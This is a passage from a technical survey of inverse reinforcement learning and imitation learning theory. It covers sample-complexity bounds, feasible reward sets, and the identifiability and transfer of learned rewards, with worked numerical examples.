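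The projection requires knowing the dynamics. When these are unknown, the algorithm approximates them with a fixed set of basis functions and uses a second recording of the same length. The squared error still falls as 1/N until it reaches a floor set by the approximation. But the bound on the error includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 when γ = 0.9, and another that grows with the sixteenth power of the size of the basis functions. These factors would make it hard to use the bound to plan data collection.

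Min-max IRL and cloning both have 1/n rates here, but the error grows with the number of reward parameters in IRL and the number of policy parameters in cloning. One example is Abbeel and Ng's grid with 64 region features, assuming that moves never fail, every episode starts in the same cell and the expert is soft-optimal. By the large-sample formula, min-max IRL needs at most about 320 demonstrations to reach a KL divergence of 0.1. A clone that estimates the probabilities of four actions separately in each of the 16,384 cells has 49,152 free parameters, so it needs about 246,000 demonstrations. If the clone instead uses a policy formula with 64 parameters that can represent the expert, its rate is as good as that of IRL. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out, IRL is preferable when the reward is simple and the policy is hard to describe, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

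### Penalties on the reward and the policy

Zhou and colleagues address the harder setting in which the learner has to explore unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, treats imitation as a game. The reward player tries to maximise

(expert's regularised return) − (learner's regularised return) − (α/2)·(average squared reward),

and the policy player tries to minimise it. The last average is a sum over the steps of the episode, with weight ω on the expert's states and actions and 1 − ω on the learner's. The regularised return subtracts τ times the KL divergence between a policy and a reference policy. A uniform reference gives the usual entropy bonus, but the reference can also be a clone of the expert.

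The penalty on the reward limits the influence of sampling noise. Suppose that at some step, the learner takes a certain action in half of its episodes, while the action appears in 52% of the demonstrations. Without a penalty, the reward that best separates the learner from the demonstrations is 1, the highest allowed. If the action had appeared in 48% of the demonstrations, the best reward would be −1. With α = 1 and ω = ½, the best rewards are about 0.04 and −0.04 instead. As in the two-road example, the curvature of the penalty means that an error in the observed frequencies affects the objective only through its square.

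This matters particularly for the demonstrations because the algorithm reuses them in every episode, so their errors do not average out as the learner practises. These errors also affect every new reward. The proof uses part of the penalty's curvature to cancel the errors and the rest to keep the reward updates stable.

The penalty on the policy similarly reduces the effect of estimation errors on planning. If a learner always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, an error of 0.1 in an estimate can make it choose an action that is 0.1 worse. With a regularised policy, the same error only slightly changes the action probabilities. When τ = 1 and two actions are about equally likely, it lowers the regularised return by about 0.00125, and halving the error reduces this loss to a quarter.

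After j tries of an action, the uncertainty about its value is roughly proportional to 1/√j. Ignoring constants, these uncertainties sum to about 200 over 10,000 episodes, and their squares sum to about 10. The average loss per episode is therefore about 0.02 if the loss is proportional to the uncertainty, and about 0.001 if it is proportional to the square of the uncertainty.

After K learner episodes with N demonstrations, the remaining gap in the regularised game is of order 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, even if the expert acts at random. The number of episodes needed grows with the fifth power of the horizon, which is a factor of ten billion for 100 steps. It can therefore be large despite the fast rate, which only describes how it grows as the target error shrinks.

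### From divergence to return

The table shows typical values of different error measures in the two-road example as the number of demonstrations grows.

| Demonstrations | Error in the weight | KL divergence | Loss of regularised return | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0066 |

With 100 times as many demonstrations, the KL divergence and the loss of regularised return fall by a factor of 100, but the difference in return falls only by a factor of ten. The return is proportional to the probability of turning left, so it changes in proportion to the error in that probability, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of the error. The loss of regularised return also falls at the faster rate because the expert's policy maximises the regularised return, and a small departure from that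 policy reduces it only to second order. For a soft-optimal expert, this loss is exactly β times the KL divergence from the learner's trajectories to the expert's.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a general conversion. If D is the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions, which is never larger than the KL divergence, the imitation gap is at most

√(6σ²D) + a term of order R·D,

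up to a logarithmic factor in the second term. R is the largest total reward in an episode. To get σ², one takes the variance in expected return that each of the expert's random choices causes and adds it up over the steps. When D falls as 1/n, the first term falls only as 1/√n.

The first term disappears if the expert is deterministic, as in the earlier result for log-loss cloning. But no finite weights make a deterministic policy soft-optimal when there is a real choice of actions, so this case conflicts with the assumption behind the simplest IRL rate. A nearly deterministic expert can be soft-optimal and still keep the first term small. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1 and β is 0.1. The expert then takes the worse action about once in 22,000 decisions, and σ² for one decision is about 0.000045. With R = 1 and ignoring constants, the fast term is larger than the first term until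 about 22,000 demonstrations, so the gap shrinks almost as 1/n up to that point.

Being able to correct mistakes easily helps less. If no single choice in a 100-step task changes the expected return by more than 1, σ² is at most 100 instead of 10,000. This makes the first term ten times smaller but does not change its rate.

A user who doesn't value randomness can also drop the bonus after learning the reward. In the two-road example, the planner then always turns left if the estimated weight is positive, and its return of 2.2 exceeds the expert's 1.98. Ten demonstrations give a positive estimate with probability 99.8%. So few are enough because the best action is clearly better than the alternative. When two actions are nearly equal in value, the learner needs a much more accurate weight to tell which is better, although choosing the wrong one also reduces the return by less.

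If the true reward is a weighted sum of the learner's features, there is a more direct bound on return that does not involve KL divergence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the imitation gap is at most

βE + 2W·(√(2v·ln(2/δ)/n) + 4B·ln(2/δ)/n),

where E is the largest difference in entropy between two policies, W is the maximum length of the weight vector and v is the total variance of the expert's feature totals. If the demonstrations hardly differ in their features, v is small and the 1/n term dominates. Otherwise the rate is 1/√n, as in the older bounds. The advantage is that this bound holds even if no policy the learner considers comes close to the expert's trajectories.

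It also shows that the entropy bonus introduces a bias. With two actions and 100 steps, E can be as large as 69, and the bound for β = 1 then never falls below 69, however many demonstrations there are. To remove this bias for an arbitrary expert, β has to shrink at a rate of 1/√n or faster as n grows.

The same problem limits what Dually Regularized AIL guarantees about return. Zhou and colleagues state that their rate does not apply to the ordinary imitation gap. Under their definition of the objective, the ordinary gap can exceed the regularised one by τ times the KL divergence between the expert and the reference policy, plus the penalty on the true reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, 100 steps and α = 1, that penalty alone can be 50.

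To keep both biases below ε, α must be of order ε/H and, if the reference policy is uniform, τ must shrink in proportion to ε. For small α, the required number of demonstrations is of order H/(αε), so setting α to order ε/H brings back the slow rate of H²/ε². A reference policy close to the expert reduces the bias from τ, but not the bias from the reward penalty.

### Luck in the demonstrations

The fast rate for min-max IRL has a further weakness when the dynamics are random. Suppose a traffic jam adds a minute to half of all trips on either of the two roads. The learner knows this probability and matches the average number of minutes saved in the demonstrations. In 100 demonstrations, the share of trips with jams is typically off by 0.05, more than the error of 0.03 in the share of left turns. If the demonstrations contain too few jams, the learner overestimates how much the driver cares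 about time.

The combined error in the share of left turns is typically 0.058. The effective dimension rises from 1 to 3.8, so the learner needs nearly four times as many demonstrations, even though the jams contain no information about the driver's preferences. In general, for a soft-optimal expert, d* is βk plus a term for the variance that random transitions and starting states add to the feature totals.

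Maximum-likelihood IRL avoids this problem. It chooses the weights under which the soft-optimal policy makes the expert's actions most probable, so in this example it counts left turns and ignores jams. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it is equivalent to min-max IRL if the dynamics are deterministic or the data is unlimited. Otherwise, the two losses differ by the expert's luck, which is the value of each state the expert reached minus the value it could have expected. This luck averages to zero over all possible demonstrations, but usually not over the ones the learner has.

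For a soft-optimal expert, they also show that maximum likelihood keeps the squared Hellinger distance at order k/n, up to logarithmic factors, with random dynamics and for any sample size. However, the estimate can be hard to compute. A downhill search reaches the minimum of the min-max loss because that loss is convex, but the likelihood loss need not be convex, so the search has no general guarantee of finding the best weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a problem with two steps, two states and two weights, in which a single demonstration gives a likelihood loss of 1.29 at weights (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them.

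They leave open whether any algorithm for entropy-regularised IRL is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random dynamics, even in small problems with finitely many states. For a related problem, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates the policy and the dynamics with flexible methods, then corrects the resulting bias in quantities that depend on the reward. It does not restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features, so its target differs from the k weights here.

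Another approach, from classical statistics, is to start from the min-max estimate and take a single Newton step on the likelihood. Under standard smoothness conditions, the resulting estimate matches maximum likelihood as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. With finitely many demonstrations, the min-max estimate may be too far from the true weights for one step to help, so a full answer would also need a finite-sample guarantee.

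## How many samples it takes to recover the reward

A soft-optimal expert occasionally makes worse choices, which help the learner estimate the reward weights. If the driver in the town with two roads always took the best action, more demonstrations would not narrow the range of stop-sign weights that fit them, even once the learner could imitate the driver perfectly.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that finding a single reward that fits is trivial, since a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any expert's behavior. Much of the theory since 2021 therefore studies how to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards and leaves the choice of one reward for later. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) note in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can help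 explain the expert's choices and can be useful after the environment changes, and both uses depend on which rewards the data rule out.

### The rewards that fit an expert

A reward is in the feasible set if the expert cannot increase its return by departing from its policy for one step. This means Q(s,a) ≤ V(s) for every state s and action a, where V(s) is the expert's return from s under that reward and Q(s,a) is the return from taking a in s and then following the expert's policy.

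Suppose a robot is either in a corridor or at its dock, and in each place it can stay or move to the other. The expert moves to the dock and stays there. Call the rewards for staying and moving a and b in the corridor, and c and d at the dock. With γ = 0.9, the expert's return is 10c from the dock and b + 9c from the corridor. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

- a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c, so that waiting in the corridor does not pay, and
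- d ≤ 1.9c − 0.9b, so that leaving the dock does not pay.

A reward of 1 for staying at the dock and 0 for everything else satisfies both inequalities. So does a reward of 1 for moving to the dock and −1 for leaving it, although staying there then earns nothing. Without the penalty for leaving, the second inequality fails, because the robot could earn the 1 repeatedly by leaving and returning.

Metelli and colleagues use an equivalent recipe that generates the whole set:

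r(s,a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)] − A(s,a).

V can be any function of the state, and the V terms are potential shaping. A(s,a) is how much the expert would lose by taking action a in state s. It is zero for the expert's actions and can be any non-negative number for the others.

The inequalities depend on the dynamics as well as on the expert. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner without data on this difficulty would infer that the person prefers carrots.

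Demonstrations alone often can't supply this information. The robot's expert never leaves the dock, so its demonstrations contain no data on what happens when a robot tries to leave. If the move always succeeds but the learner thinks it succeeds only 90% of the time, the learner's second inequality becomes d ≤ 1.81c − 0.81b. Its limit on d is off by 0.09 × (c − b), or up to 0.18 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. Most of the bounds below are therefore on the number of samples of the dynamics, not the number of demonstrations.

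### Finding one reward that works

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) look for one non-zero reward that depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy optimal in the true environment. The learner knows the expert's policy but has to estimate the dynamics, so each sample is an observed transition.

For each state and each action the expert avoids there, the advantage of the expert's action over the avoided one is a weighted sum of the n state rewards. The weights form a vector that depends on the dynamics, and a reward makes the expert's policy optimal if its dot product with every such vector is at least zero. In some problems, only the zero reward meets this condition. In others, non-zero rewards meet it, but at least one dot product is always exactly zero. An arbitrarily small error in the estimated dynamics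 can make that product negative, so no finite sample is enough for these problems.

Komanduru and Honorio exclude both cases with a condition called β-strict separability. It requires that there be a reward, with absolute values that add up to 1, under which the expert's action is better than every alternative by at least β in every state. Their method picks the smallest reward that gives the expert's action an estimated advantage of at least 1 in every state, so it can't pick the zero reward.

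The proof compares this choice with the reward in the condition. Suppose each entry of the estimated vectors is off by at most e. Multiplying the separating reward by 1/(β − e) gives it an estimated advantage of at least 1, so the chosen reward, being the smallest, has a total size of at most 1/(β − e). The errors can then lower its advantage by at most e/(β − e), which is no more than 1 if e ≤ β/2. The chosen reward therefore also works under the true dynamics. With n states and k actions, the number of transitions that ensures this with probability 1 − δ is

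m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ),

where every state has a probability of at least α of coming directly after the starting state.

Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order n² log(nk), which treats α and β as constants. But the probabilities of n states add up to 1, so α is at most 1/n and the bound grows at least as fast as n³. The bound is also very loose. In the dock problem, a reward of 1 at the dock gives β = 1, and with α = ½ and 95% confidence the bound is about 27 million transitions. Someone who knew that the dynamics were deterministic could learn them by trying each action once in each place.

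Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the number of trajectories must grow at least as fast as n log n, where n is the number of states. In their hard problems, the expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the only other action shifts these probabilities slightly. They choose the shifts using well-separated points on a sphere, so that the reward paired with each problem fails in all the others. Picking the right reward from this collection then requires identifying the problem, and Fano's inequality limits how reliably that can be done with a given amount of data. For 1,000 states and two actions, n log n is about 6,900 and n² log(nk) is about 7.6 million, so the true requirement is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000 even before counting α.

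### Estimating the whole set

Metelli and colleagues assume a simulator that the learner can start in any state. One sample is one query: the learner names a state, an action and a time step, and receives a next state and the expert's action in the named state. The estimate is accurate to ε if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in every entry, and vice versa. For S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that the number of queries must be at least of order

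H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

This holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all the samples are needed to learn the dynamics. Transitions from one state-action pair give no information about another pair, which gives the factor SA. If the dynamics can change from step to step, the learner has to sample each step separately, which gives one factor of H. Fixed dynamics remove that factor, so H³ becomes H².

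The other H² comes from the effect in the dock example. An error in a transition probability moves the limit on a reward by that error times a difference in value between states, which can be of order H over H steps. The probabilities must therefore be accurate to about ε/H. This takes about H²/ε² draws, because the error of an estimated probability falls as one over the square root of the number of draws.

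The terms in brackets come from two hard problems. In one, a single action leads to a good state slightly more often than the expert's action does. The learner must find that action, because the expert's choice is optimal only if that action has a lower immediate reward. Finding it with confidence 1 − δ gives the term log(1/δ). In the other problem, each action the expert avoids can send the robot to any of about S next states, with probabilities that follow one of exponentially many patterns. If there were only one reward to consider, the learner would need to estimate only the average value of the next state. But for any pattern of estimation errors, the feasible set contains a reward that is sensitive to it, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution, which takes about S times as many samples.

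Uniform sampling, a very simple method, nearly achieves this order. It queries every state, action and step once per round, and stops when its confidence intervals are narrow enough. But the constants are large. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and 97% confidence, the explicit lower bound is 6.8 million queries and the upper bound is about 3 trillion.

The guarantee also requires rewards that can differ between actions. Suppose the expert's action leads to outcome G 50.1% of the time and to outcome B otherwise, while the alternative leads to each half the time. If the 50.1% is misestimated as 49.9%, state rewards alone can explain the expert's choice only if B's reward is at least as high as G's. A true reward of 1 for G and −1 for B is then at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set, however small the error in the probability was. If actions can have rewards too,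 adding a tiny bonus for the expert's action brings the true reward into the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues show that requiring a margin, as Komanduru and Honorio do, doesn't remove this instability when the aim is to recover the whole set.

### Without a simulator

A learner without a simulator can sample a state only by reaching it. AceIRL, an algorithm by Lindner and colleagues, explores in episodes from a fixed start and sees what the expert would do in each state it reaches. It computes how uncertain the reward still is for each state and action, then plans a policy to maximize that uncertainty as if it were a reward. The full version also predicts how much the next batch of episodes will reduce the uncertainty, and ignores policies that can no longer be optimal.

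In an environment with four long paths, random exploration needed about 17,800 samples to bring the loss below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. The simple version of AceIRL needed about 24,200 and the full version about 10,800, while uniform sampling from a simulator needed only 1,900. The full version's advantage almost disappeared when it updated its exploration policy every 200 episodes instead of every 50. In small random problems and a small grid, random exploration did about as well as AceIRL, presumably because their states are easy to reach.

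Zhao and colleagues also study a learner with a fixed dataset and no further access to the environment. When the data are the expert's trajectories, each sample is a demonstration. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever data are scarce, so with high probability no estimated reward exceeds the true one. An overestimated reward then cannot lead a planner that uses the estimate in the same environment to choose an untried action.

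Recovering the reward takes many more demonstrations than imitation does. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and an allowed loss of a tenth of the maximum return, the bound is about 60 million demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 20,000 for cloning a deterministic expert. The reward-recovery guarantee covers every reward in the set at once, whereas cloning only requires reproducing one policy.

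| Result | One sample | What has to be accurate | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | A simulator query | Every entry of every reward | H³SA·(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Lindner and colleagues | An observed transition with the expert's action | The return of policies planned from the rewards | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed data | A demonstration | The expert's value under every reward | H³S²/ε² |
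| Zhao and colleagues, with exploration | An episode with expert feedback | Every policy's value under every reward | H⁴S²A/ε² |

AceIRL's bound has one factor of S fewer than the bound in the last row, but the two are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues calculate that covering all rewards at once would add the missing factor to AceIRL's bound. They also construct pairs of problems that are identical by Lindner and colleagues' measure of error but far apart by the measure Zhao and colleagues use.

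"Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?" concludes that IRL is not much harder. With a fixed dataset, the rate has the usual form apart from a factor of up to S for covering all rewards. The evidence is weaker for a learner that explores. The lower bound is of order H³SA·min{S, A}/ε², and with 1,000 states and four actions the upper bound is larger by a factor of 250H. The upper bound also applies only when ε is below 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). For ten steps, ten states and two actions, that is about 10⁻¹⁷, far smaller than any error a user would ask for.

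### Large state spaces

All of these bounds grow with S, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions. Theorists often try to avoid this problem by assuming that the dynamics and the reward are both linear in d known features. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that, even under this assumption, the number of expert queries needed to learn the feasible set must grow in proportion to S. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it in any state.

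The hard part is learning the expert's policy. If that policy is already known, the method of Lazzati and colleagues needs only about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, and this number doesn't depend on S. There is also a computational problem, because the set contains infinitely many rewards and no program can list them all.

They therefore replace membership in the feasible set with a degree of compatibility, which depends on how much return the expert loses under a reward compared with the best policy. In the town, weights of +1 and +0.01 per stop sign are both outside the feasible set, because under either one the driver should turn right. But the expert loses 1.62 under the first weight and only 0.016 under the second, so the evidence against +0.01 is much weaker.

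Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment before it receives any reward. When a user then proposes a reward, the algorithm estimates the best possible return and the expert's return under that reward, and accepts the reward if the difference is small enough. With linear dynamics and rewards, the number of episodes doesn't depend on the number of states, S. With finitely many states and without this linear structure, the number of episodes is of order H³SA·(S + log(1/δ))/ε², which they prove is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

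The same lower bound holds for reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores first and finds out afterwards which reward to maximise. The extra factor of S thus seems to come from having to prepare for any reward, whether or not an expert is involved. Consistent with this, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves a better rate when the user has only a few candidate rewards. With 1,000 states and 95% confidence, its condition allows up to about 127 candidates.

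### Imperfect experts

To shrink the true feasible set, the learner needs a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations from several environments or from weaker experts, because more accurate estimates of the dynamics don't make the set smaller. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines an optimal expert with others whose return is at most a known amount ξ below the optimum in every state.

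Suppose a second robot always stays where it is, and its owner knows that its return is at most ξ = 1 below the expert's. From the corridor, its return is 10a and the expert's is b + 9c, so a must be at least 0.1b + 0.9c − 0.1. The first inequality for the dock problem already required a to be at most 0.1b + 0.9c. The reward for waiting in the corridor must therefore lie in a range 0.1 wide, whereas before it could be anything from −1 to that upper limit. The reward for leaving the dock remains as uncertain as before, because neither robot ever leaves it.

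A weaker expert is thus most informative when it behaves very differently from the best one but achieves nearly the same return. Its data still can't rule out the zero reward, under which all policies have the same return.

Poiani and colleagues count queries to a simulator that returns a next state and an action from every expert. They describe the problem as statistically harder than with one expert, because the learner also has to estimate how often the weaker experts take each action. This adds a term to their lower bound of order at most S·log(1/δ)/(π_min·ε²), where π_min is the smallest probability with which a weaker expert takes one of its actions. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and π_min = 1%, the added term is about 30,000/ε², compared with 4.1 million/ε² for the single-expert term, so in this example at least, most of the queries are still needed to learn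 the dynamics.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that the expert is optimal. For each demonstrator, the user specifies a limit on how far its return falls short of the optimum, and the method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one portal and ignored the rest, so each was far from optimal. If a reward made using portal 7 a serious mistake, the demonstrator who uses that portal would exceed its limit, so the method discards that reward.

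With 100 demonstrations from each of the 20 demonstrators, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward averaged 0.043, down from 0.389 with one demonstrator. A maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55 because it fits the reward to the demonstrators' average behaviour, and on average they ignore nearly every portal. In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

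Part of this advantage may come from how the method chooses a reward. The set still contains a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues select the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy assumed to be much worse. The maximum-entropy learner had no such policy to compare with. The method also depends on the declared limits, because a loose limit excludes few rewards and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The proof that weak demonstrators can recover the optimal expert's set requires some of them to be close to their limits.

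### Averaging the set

A user who needs one policy can also plan with the average of the feasible rewards. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its return under the average reward equals its average return over the set. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the smallest average loss.

The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that giving equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. In the dock problem, about 34% of these rewards make the expert's policy optimal. By symmetry, another 34% make the opposite policy optimal, which leaves an average of 16% for each of the other two policies.

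Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, choosing the limits so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share of the allowed rewards. They call the average over the feasible set the centroid. After rescaling, it assigns 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in states the expert visits, and 1/A to each of the A actions in states the expert never visits. For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, the centroid is the log-probability of each action under the expert's policy. CoPT-AIL uses the same quantity, taken from a cloned policy, as its starting reward.

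The centroid for a deterministic expert doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the learner needs only enough demonstrations to see every state the expert visits at least once. Let S_E be the number of these states and p the smallest probability that a single demonstration passes through any one of them. A given state is missing from N independent demonstrations with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). By the union bound, the probability that at least one state is missing is at most S_E·e^(−pN). Setting this equal to δ gives

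N ≥ log(S_E/δ)/p.

In the town, the expert visits four states, counting the depot, and the rarest is the side street with p = 0.1. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 44 demonstrations. With 100 states, it gives 760 for p = 0.01 and 76,000 for p = 0.0001. Imitation is less sensitive to such rare states.

The formula has no ε because the learner recovers the centroid exactly. If the expert is soft-optimal, the learner has to estimate action probabilities instead of noting single actions. The bound then becomes 16·log²(4SA/δ)/(p·ε²·π_min), where π_min is now a lower limit on the probability of any action. With 100 states, four actions, p = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and π_min = 0.01, the bound is about 1.7 billion demonstrations.

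Recovering the centroid is much easier than recovering the expert's reward, but the centroid can be very different from that reward. It rewards the learner for repeating the expert's actions, whatever those actions achieve. Lazzati and Metelli planned with the centroid on a 10-by-10 grid after reversing the effect of every direction, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy still mostly repeated the expert's actions.

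## Rewards that hold in new environments and how to choose demonstrations

A learner that tries to recover the expert's own reward can be wrong in the same way as the centroid, because a single environment may not let it distinguish a reward for an action from a reward for the action's outcome.

### A robot, two buttons and two rooms

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two buttons. The left button takes it to the kitchen and the right button takes it to the office. From either room, both buttons take it back to the hall. One possible reward is 1 for each step in the kitchen. Another is 0.9 for each press of the left button in the hall, wherever that leads. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, pressing left in the hall is worth 0.9 more than pressing right under either reward, because the kitchen's reward of 1 arrives one step later and is discounted to 0.9.

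Under both rewards, a soft-optimal robot with an entropy bonus of strength 1 therefore presses left in the hall 71% of the time and presses either button with equal probability in the rooms. Every possible demonstration has the same probability under the two rewards, so no number of demonstrations from this building can distinguish them. The rewards lead to different behaviour only if the building changes.

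| Building | Left presses if the kitchen is rewarded | Left presses if the button is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 71% |
| Doors swapped | 29% | 71% |
| Both doors locked | 50% | 71% |

Suppose the true reward is for being in the kitchen, but the learner has inferred the button reward. After the swap, a planner that always takes the best action under the inferred reward keeps pressing left, so it never reaches the kitchen and its true return is 0. Pressing right would have given 4.74.

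Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy π soft-optimal with v as its value:

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)].

The robot has three states and two actions, so its reward has six entries. The policy fixes one number in each state, which leaves three degrees of freedom, one value of v per state. Raising v equally in every state only adds a constant to every reward, which never changes the best policy. The other two degrees of freedom can change what a planner does in a new building.

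### When a second environment settles the reward

An action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to. Changing the dynamics changes only the second part, so observing an expert with the same reward in two environments gives the learner a way to separate the two parts. Cao and colleagues prove that the expert's two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that any reward change that amounts to potential shaping in both environments must be constant.

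They did not check this condition in their own experiments, and it is hard to check as they state it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each state in each environment, they write the reward change from shaping at that state alone as a vector, which gives 2S vectors for two environments with S states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these vectors have rank 2S − 1. The rank cannot be higher, because shaping can add the same constant to the reward in both environments.

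The robot example needs a rank of 5. Swapping the doors rules out the button reward but gives a rank of only 4. The robot still alternates between the hall and a room in both buildings, so the learner can add 2 to the reward in the hall and subtract 1.8 in both rooms without changing behaviour in either building. This lowers the kitchen's reward from 1 to −0.8. In a building where the robot could stay in the kitchen, a planner using this reward would make it leave immediately. If the swapped building also lets the robot stay in the kitchen by pressing left there, the rank rises to 5, and the two buildings together determine the reward.

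Two experts can also be enough in the same environment if they discount the future differently and the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. Specifically, the differences between the actions' transition matrices must have rank S − 1. In the robot's original building, the rank is 1 instead of the required 2 because the choice of button matters only in the hall. The same rank condition determines whether one expert is enough when the reward depends only on the state.

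Environments often pass the rank test without special design. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and every one had the required rank of 35. Two 100-cell grids also passed, although they differed only in how often moves went astray (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other).

Other rewards stay hidden however many environments the learner sees. If the weather changes in a way that no action affects, a reward for sunshine never influences the expert's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

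This ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer. Any reward that fits two environments also works in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not rule out any more candidate rewards. They tested this on a 400-state grid where the agent could not control the wind. After the learner had seen four experts under different wind patterns, more experts did not rule out any more candidates. The reward was still ambiguous, but it led to the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

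In their model of a firm's investment decisions, the productivity shocks are also outside the firm's control. The rank was 552, well short of the required 799. Even so, a reward learned from two environments with small shocks predicted behaviour in a third with shocks at least 15 times as large. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, they could identify it exactly.

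### How different the environments must be

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that learning from one environment does not guarantee exact transfer to another, even if the two are almost the same. To guarantee the right policy under every small change to the dynamics, and under any safety limits, the learner must know the reward up to a constant. Any neighbourhood of the original dynamics, however small, contains two environments that together rule out every other reward.

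Safety limits add another ambiguity. In one example, a soft-optimal expert would choose the better of two actions 88% of the time, but a rule caps it at 75%. Any larger reward for that action would explain the same behaviour. A learner that ignores the cap infers a reward difference of 1.10 when the true difference is 2, so it would still choose the action only 75% of the time if the cap were removed.

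All the rank conditions assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. The 2023 paper includes a bound for finite samples, but it covers only performance in the original environment. The bound comes to about 25,000 demonstrations for 64 features, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the largest return.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a pair of environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be nearly useless in practice. Their example has two states, only one of which gives a reward. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the unrewarded state makes staying there more likely by a small amount b, and no other choice matters. The rank condition holds for any b above zero, but the opposite of the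 true reward explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to leave the rewarded state, planning with this opposite reward loses about 4.81.

The learner needs more data when b is smaller. If b is 0.01, the expert takes the action in question 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under its opposite. The learner needs about 200,000 observations of that choice to tell the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence. If b is 0.5, about 50 are enough.

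Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. Each environment has a space of shaping changes that its expert's behaviour cannot reveal. The first principal angle between two such spaces is always zero, since both contain the constants. The second, θ, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

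ε̂ / (C · sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem and on the regularisation. Reducing θ from 60° to 6° makes this bound 91 times as large. To compensate, the learner has to make ε̂ 91 times as small. Their algorithm needs a number of demonstrations from each expert of order 1/ε̂², so the requirement grows by a factor of about 8,300.

The constant makes the bound unsuitable for planning how much data to collect. With an entropy bonus, 1/C contains the factors A^(2+H) and exp(2RH/β), where A is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ) and R is the largest reward. For four actions, γ = 0.9 and R = β = 1, the product of these two factors is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Using the Tsallis entropy as the regulariser makes the dependence on H polynomial instead of exponential.

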